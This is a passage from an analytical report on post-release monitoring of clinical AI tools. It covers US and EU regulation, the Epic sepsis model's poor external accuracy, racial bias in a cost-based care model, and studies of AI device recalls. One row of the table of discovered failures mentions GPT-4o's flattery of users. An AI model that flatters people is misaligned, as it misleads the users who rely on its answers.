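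RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports the American Hospital Association's complaint that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for AI-specific risks. The association wants the tool to cover bias, hallucination (output that a model makes up) and model drift. The request is reasonable because if 20 hospitals each describe a missed patient in free text, a regulator has to read every report closely to find a pattern. Separate fields for the model version, the type of fault and the affected input would let a computer count similar reports.

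Better categories would still not reveal a gradual decline in performance. If the deterioration score's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, it would miss 15 deteriorating patients for every 1,000 patients scored, instead of 10. No nurse could pick out the five extra misses to report, because they look exactly like the ten expected ones. To detect drift, a regulator needs regular performance figures as well as reports of single events.

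### Which medical tools the FDA oversees

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
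4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations.

A model that analyzes mammograms fails the first condition, so it is a device. The deterioration score would probably fail the fourth, because the agency believes professionals have little time to review advice on urgent decisions.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, provided that it meets all the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that this is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, since most of the earlier policy remains. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation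 of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) calls the recent approach "somewhat deregulatory". The two descriptions are compatible, but the change removes nearly all the duties discussed below for a developer whose software narrowly failed the old conditions.

Manufacturers of software that counts as a medical device have duties that makers of other software do not, including registration, a quality management system and adverse-event reports. Most AI devices also go through a review before sale. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 of them by June 2026, mostly by finding them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. None appeared to use generative AI, although many hospital uses of generative AI, such as drafting notes, would not need authorisation.

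Device law was written for products that stay largely the same after review, so a significant change can require a new submission. Congress relaxed this requirement in 2022 by letting manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. The developer of the deterioration score might propose to recalibrate the model twice a year on recent outcomes, and to release each new version only if its sensitivity stays above 78% and its calibration slope is between 0.9 and 1.1. Once the FDA had accepted the plan, the developer could make those changes without a new submission. Adding a new kind of input would still require one unless the plan covered it.

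Such plans remove a reason to leave a model alone when its performance declines, but they do not by themselves ensure that anyone notices the decline. Recalibrating the model would also require outcome data from hospitals, and the model's alerts would already have changed some of those outcomes. The FDA's final guidance on writing these plans, issued in August 2025, is not binding.

The FDA published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025 and planned to finish it in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. The Congressional Research Service's June overview mentions final guidance on change plans and cybersecurity, but no final version of this document. The FDA also requested comments in 2025 on measuring the performance of AI devices in real use. The comment period closed that December, and the request created no duties. Congress has since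 told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after release.

### The end of the US disclosure rule

The 31-item disclosure rule for predictive tools in certified health-record software remains in force until 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic points out that developers' related duty to apply risk management to these tools will also end. ONC had proposed removing 34 of 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It eventually removed 14, and Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that it stopped well short of its original plan. ONC still chose to end the AI disclosure requirement, although a large majority of those who commented on it opposed the removal.

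ONC holds that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. But a tool that meets the four conditions is not a device, so the FDA's duties do not apply to it, and the rules against discrimination do not address whether it is accurate for everyone. From 28 December, hospitals will depend on their contracts to get disclosures from developers. A large health system can insist on these disclosures, but a rural hospital may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

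### Federal agencies and banks

When a federal agency deploys AI, the White House's Office of Management and Budget places most of the duties on that agency. Its memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It required agencies to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to document these practices, and had to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements unless a senior official granted a waiver. The memo applies to veterans' hospitals but not to private hospitals that use the same tool.

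Banks have a longer tradition of checking models. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks for "effective challenge" of their models by people who were independent of the developers, competent to criticise the model and influential enough to get it changed. The regulators also asked banks to compare predictions with outcomes, even for purchased models whose vendors would not reveal how they worked.

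Hospitals could most usefully copy banks' use of independent reviewers. Under the plan for the deterioration score, the same data scientist might retrain the model and then judge its accuracy, whereas a bank would want someone else to judge it. The EU already relies on banks' governance practices to some extent, since Article 26 treats a financial institution as having met its monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in financial law. But a lender learns whether a loan was repaid and can employ specialists to study thousands of loans, while a small hospital has no such specialists and too few cases.

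### Whether monitoring should be compulsory

Device makers mostly told the FDA that it needs no new framework for AI. AdvaMed, a trade association, argued that quality management systems already provide the right structure. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed what these systems cover, including user feedback, complaints, faulty products and surveillance after sale. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints. A second set of rules could make companies document the same work twice.

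These controls can work when somebody notices a fault, but they are weaker against drift, which rarely prompts a complaint. A manufacturer's logs might show that the alert rate had changed, but they would not contain confirmed outcomes unless hospitals sent them. Existing rules would be enough only if regulators interpreted them as requiring developers to seek those outcomes and gave hospitals a reason to supply them.

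Supporters of more oversight want different things. Dolin and colleagues want statistically valid monitoring to be standard for AI in digital health. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the legal powers it lacks. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, defended the FDA's existing framework but accepted mandatory studies after release for high-risk devices.

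The objection about small organisations deserves more weight than the one about duplicate paperwork. The EU weakened its AI literacy duty partly because of the burden on smaller firms, and a hospital with one ward could not produce meaningful quarterly accuracy figures. If every deployer had to produce them, some would give up tools that help their patients, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

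A better rule would give each side the work it can do. The developer would pool results from all its customers and report accuracy, including for small groups of patients. Each hospital would check its own data feed and alert rate, send outcomes to the developer, and report changes in its equipment and laboratory units. This would probably raise the price of some tools, but the developer could spread the cost over every customer.

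Evidence on whether organisations obey such duties is thin. The main European duties have not started, and few countries are ready to enforce them. By summer 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points, while Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were awaiting national decisions. In the United States, surveys show that a little over half of hospitals monitor most of their models, but this monitoring is mainly voluntary. RAPS reports that problems with complaint handling and risk management are among those FDA inspectors record most often under the current quality rules. That finding covers all kinds of devices and gives no rates, but it weakens the claim that existing controls already work well.

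Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, provides a rare example of a government checking AI vendors' compliance after release. Its WISeR pilot uses AI from six vendors to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a portal that was not ready. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, raising the overall approval rate to 84%. The software may have been right to refer some of these cases to a person. The administrators did not announce the demands, which became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

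## Failures found after release, and who found them

Medicare's administrators acted on problems with the WISeR vendors within three months. Other faults have lasted for years, including one in a tool that hundreds of hospitals used. How long a fault lasts depends largely on who can see it and whether anyone is measuring what has gone wrong.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose patient record software runs in a large share of US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Epic had developed the model on records from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

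Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) gives the AUROC as 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. Alerts could have helped most in the 183 hospitalisations where the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but these made up only one in 38 of the hospitalisations with an alert.

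Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh considered this definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Epic later switched to an international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, and told Becker's Hospital Review that this had not existed when it developed its first model. But Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, two years before the model's release, so Epic had time to test the model against it.

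A model that learns from when clinicians act can end up predicting their actions. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture. The order raises the model's score at 10:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:45. If a test counts every prediction before 10:45, the model gets credit for a 25-minute warning, although the doctor had suspected sepsis since 10:00.

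In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
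|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. It may slightly understate the model's performance, because each patient was judged by their highest score up to the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while those without it typically stayed for 86 hours and may have had many more chances to get a high score. Still, only the last row covers alerts that could have given a doctor new information.

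Routine monitoring could have caught the problem quickly, using scores the hospital already had. Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day, so it would have collected 100 in under two weeks. With 100 cases, the confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.63 runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.69, entirely below Epic's range. But a dashboard that counted every prediction up to discharge would have shown an AUROC of about 0.87, which would have looked reassuring.

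The study came out in June 2021, about three years after the model's release and 20 months after the last patient in the data. Nurses had complained in spring 2020 about the number of alerts, but not about missed cases.

### Epic's reply and the second model

Later studies showed that one hospital cannot rely on another's results. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

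*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of seven Epic tools and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Only three of the 22 studies concerned sepsis, so this figure is less solid than the number of studies suggests. Those three were the nine-hospital comparison and the two Michigan studies, whose dates overlap, so some patients were probably counted twice. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first model.

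Epic's other tools had mixed results. Its end-of-life index had a pooled AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.89 in the company's own tests. Its deterioration index reached 0.79, close to what Epic had reported.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models. It also said that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients, and that researchers had independently validated the model at four health systems. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic began developing this model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared. Epic released it in 2022.

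The validation supports Epic's reply. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters after the four systems had switched to the new model, while the old one ran silently alongside it. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With both models set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new one's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, about twice the old one's. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

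The new model still needs local checks. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its nurses too many alerts. All four systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients, so the results do not apply to a hospital that installs it unchanged.

More than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, years after Michigan researchers reported that it missed two-thirds of cases. Michigan's own hospital used it for alerts until around November 2024, more than three years after that report. Wong and colleagues say the four systems could not test both versions silently because clinical care depended on the alerts. This may also be why they kept the old model for so long.

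### Other tests of vendors' tools

A tool can have a good AUROC and still miss nearly all the patients it is meant to find. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score at three large health systems. The AUROC was 0.815, but the score flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder within a year.

A tool with low accuracy may still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports on two children's emergency departments where an alert prompted staff to gather and discuss the patient. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, but after its introduction, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner (95% interval 1.5 to 32 minutes). Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, which could be due to chance. The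 study compared two periods, so other changes in care may explain some of the improvement.

Some models work well at new sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that Duke's Sepsis Watch had an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites in a community health system. The evaluation was not fully independent, because the team included Sendak, who worked on Duke's model labels.

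### A racial bias that cost data hid

Many US health systems use commercial models to help choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these models. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor considered whether to enrol them.

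The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help, although the model did not use race as an input.

The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and its users treated this as a measure of need. Suppose two patients have diabetes and heart failure. One lives near a clinic and is billed $9,000 a year. The other cannot take time off work, misses appointments and is billed $6,000. Even a model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Barriers to getting care, distrust and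 discrimination may contribute.

The model predicted cost well, so testing it more thoroughly against cost would not have helped. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A fairness check based on cost would therefore have found little wrong. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated the accuracy of ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

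Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the sickest patients at each score would have made it 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The paper describes plans to improve the product but does not report that any hospital had received the new version. The researchers also accepted that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for a programme partly meant to save money, which helps explain why nobody questioned it.

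The data came from 2013 to 2015, so the bias had existed for at least four years at publication. Routine monitoring would have found it only if someone had compared the scores with a second outcome, such as the number of active illnesses. The same kind of check is useful for other tools. The hypothetical deterioration score predicts transfers to intensive care, so its hospital could also check whether it flags patients who die on the ward without a transfer. If doctors are slower to transfer some groups of patients, the hospital would miss the problem by looking only at transfer records.

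The faults in the sepsis model and the cost model did not depend on drift, and could have been just as serious from the first day of use. A chart of change from a baseline set after release would have stayed flat, so a hospital also needs to check whether the baseline is good enough.

### What recalls count

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from the market. Two studies counted recalls among AI devices on the FDA's list: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

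| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
| Link with missing clinical evidence | Odds ratio 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not of devices, and recalled devices had three such events on average. About 3% of devices had a recall within a year of clearance and about 8% within five years.

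The two estimates of the link between missing clinical evidence and recalls differ more than the underlying data do. In Ren and colleagues' figures, manufacturers recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a clinical study (2.6%) and 30 of the 398 without a reported one (7.5%). That gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 3, close to Lee's. The estimates differ mainly because of what each team adjusted for and how it grouped the devices.

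Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Ren and colleagues also accounted for whether the device included hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, part of Lee's odds ratio reflects hardware faults.

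Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because their model includes the safety problems reported for each device. If poor testing lets a fault through, and the fault leads to reports and then a recall, adjusting for the reports hides part of the harm from poor testing. They also had more than 30 variables and only 43 recalls, so they used a method that shrinks weak effects towards zero. Their figure of 1.39 applies to devices whose documents did not say whether a study existed, not to those whose manufacturers said they had done none. A modest link seems likely, but neither study can show that missing tests caused the recalls.

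Many of the recalls probably had nothing to do with a model's predictions. The FDA's list includes scanners and implants that contain some AI, and 29 of the 43 recalled devices in the later study combined software and hardware. Lee and colleagues attribute 27 of their 182 events to physical or biochemical hazards. Another 44 involved delays or loss of function, which a broken part or an ordinary software bug can cause. The 109 diagnostic or measurement errors are the most likely to have come from a model, but they could also have come from faulty sensors. Neither study separates faults in the AI from faults in the rest of the device.

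A recall can be a sign that someone was monitoring the device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but had 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Large companies might also sell more complex equipment, or have more staff to investigate complaints. A developer that never checks its tool will find no faults and issue no recalls. If a developer corrects a bad threshold in a routine update, the fault may not be counted either, since the study excluded updates that nobody had labelled as recalls.

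When Lee's study ended, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

### Adverse-event reports

Adverse-event reports should give earlier warning than recalls, because anyone who uses a device can send one. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of these reports, and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found no match in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. The search may have missed some reports because it relied on the names of devices and manufacturers.

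Manufacturers recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both of these sources, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. This does not show that the reports predicted the recalls, because the analysis recorded whether anyone had ever reported a problem, but not whether the report came before the recall. A safety notice tells users about a corrective action, so it may announce the same correction as the recall.

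The reports are also vague about causes. The most common problem, found in 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. A regulator cannot tell from this label whether a nurse ignored clear instructions or the screen's design made the mistake likely. The reports for nine of the recalled devices had too little information to classify.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports either, because they do not record how many patients a device served. A device with no reports may be safe or hardly used, or its errors may be hard to see. For example, patients whom the cost model ranked too low would not have known they had missed a place in a programme, so they had nothing to report.

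### How the known failures came to light

The table below groups failures, including several from earlier sections, by who found them. "Outside researchers" means people who did not work for the developer, even if their own hospital used the tool.

| Found by | Failure | What earlier checks missed | Time to discovery | Would routine monitoring have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | Stanford's artery-disease tool | Weak steps after the model's output | Under a year | It did |
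| Routine monitoring | Clalit's model for predicting hospital care | A shift in one blood test | Not reported | It did, though the effect on accuracy is unclear |
| Planned checks and staff | Penda's AI Consult | Slow responses with many users | Weeks | Yes, by timing responses |
| Planned checks | Amsterdam's Smart Check | Extra investigations and a possible reversed bias | Months | The pilot's measurements did |
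| Staff | Michigan's surge in sepsis alerts | The effects of a pandemic | Weeks | Yes, from weekly alert counts |
| Staff, in part | Allegheny County's wrong scores | Database queries that returned false zeros | Not reported | Yes, from counts of zero inputs |
| Staff and users | GPT-4o's flattery | No required test measured it | Days | Only with a measure of flattery |
| Staff and lawyers | Robodebt | The rule was unlawful | Before launch | Unnecessary, since officials had the warnings |
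| Outside researchers | Epic's first sepsis model | Poor accuracy before clinicians acted | About three years | Yes, if it counted only early predictions |
| Outside researchers | Epic's opioid risk score | Very low sensitivity | Not reported | Yes, from counts of missed cases |
| Outside researchers | The cost model | Cost was a poor measure of need | At least four years | Only with a second outcome |
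| Journalists, apparently | Smart Check's higher flag rate for parents | The city had not checked this group | After the pilot | Yes, with a check of this group |
| Government administrators | Medicare's WISeR vendors | Late decisions and apparently wrong denials | Three months | Yes, from delays and reviewed denials |

Staff and users mostly found faults visible in their daily work, often within days or weeks. Outside researchers found errors that no single case would reveal, and the two with known dates took years to find. A hospital that waits for complaints will probably learn about excessive alerts, but it could keep using a model with a less visible error, like the cost model, indefinitely. Simple counts of zeros, missed cases or parents would have revealed several of the faults, but somebody had to decide to do them.

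The number of rows in each group is a poor measure of how often each route works. Researchers and journalists publish what they find, but a hospital that quickly repairs a broken data feed has no reason to write a paper about it, so the table probably understates what routine monitoring catches. It also omits failures that nobody has noticed. These cases can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many decision-support models are in use. The recall studies have a known total, but it covers only devices on the FDA's list.

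None of the studies behind these cases compares sites that monitor a tool with similar sites that do not. The case for monitoring therefore depends on judging afterwards what it would have caught, which is easier once someone has explained the fault. Researchers could ask whether Epic customers that had checked the first sepsis model on their own patients replaced it sooner than those that had not. For a stronger test, they could give a monitoring service to randomly chosen hospitals, plant the same fault in a silent copy of a tool at every hospital in the study, and measure how long each one took to notice it.
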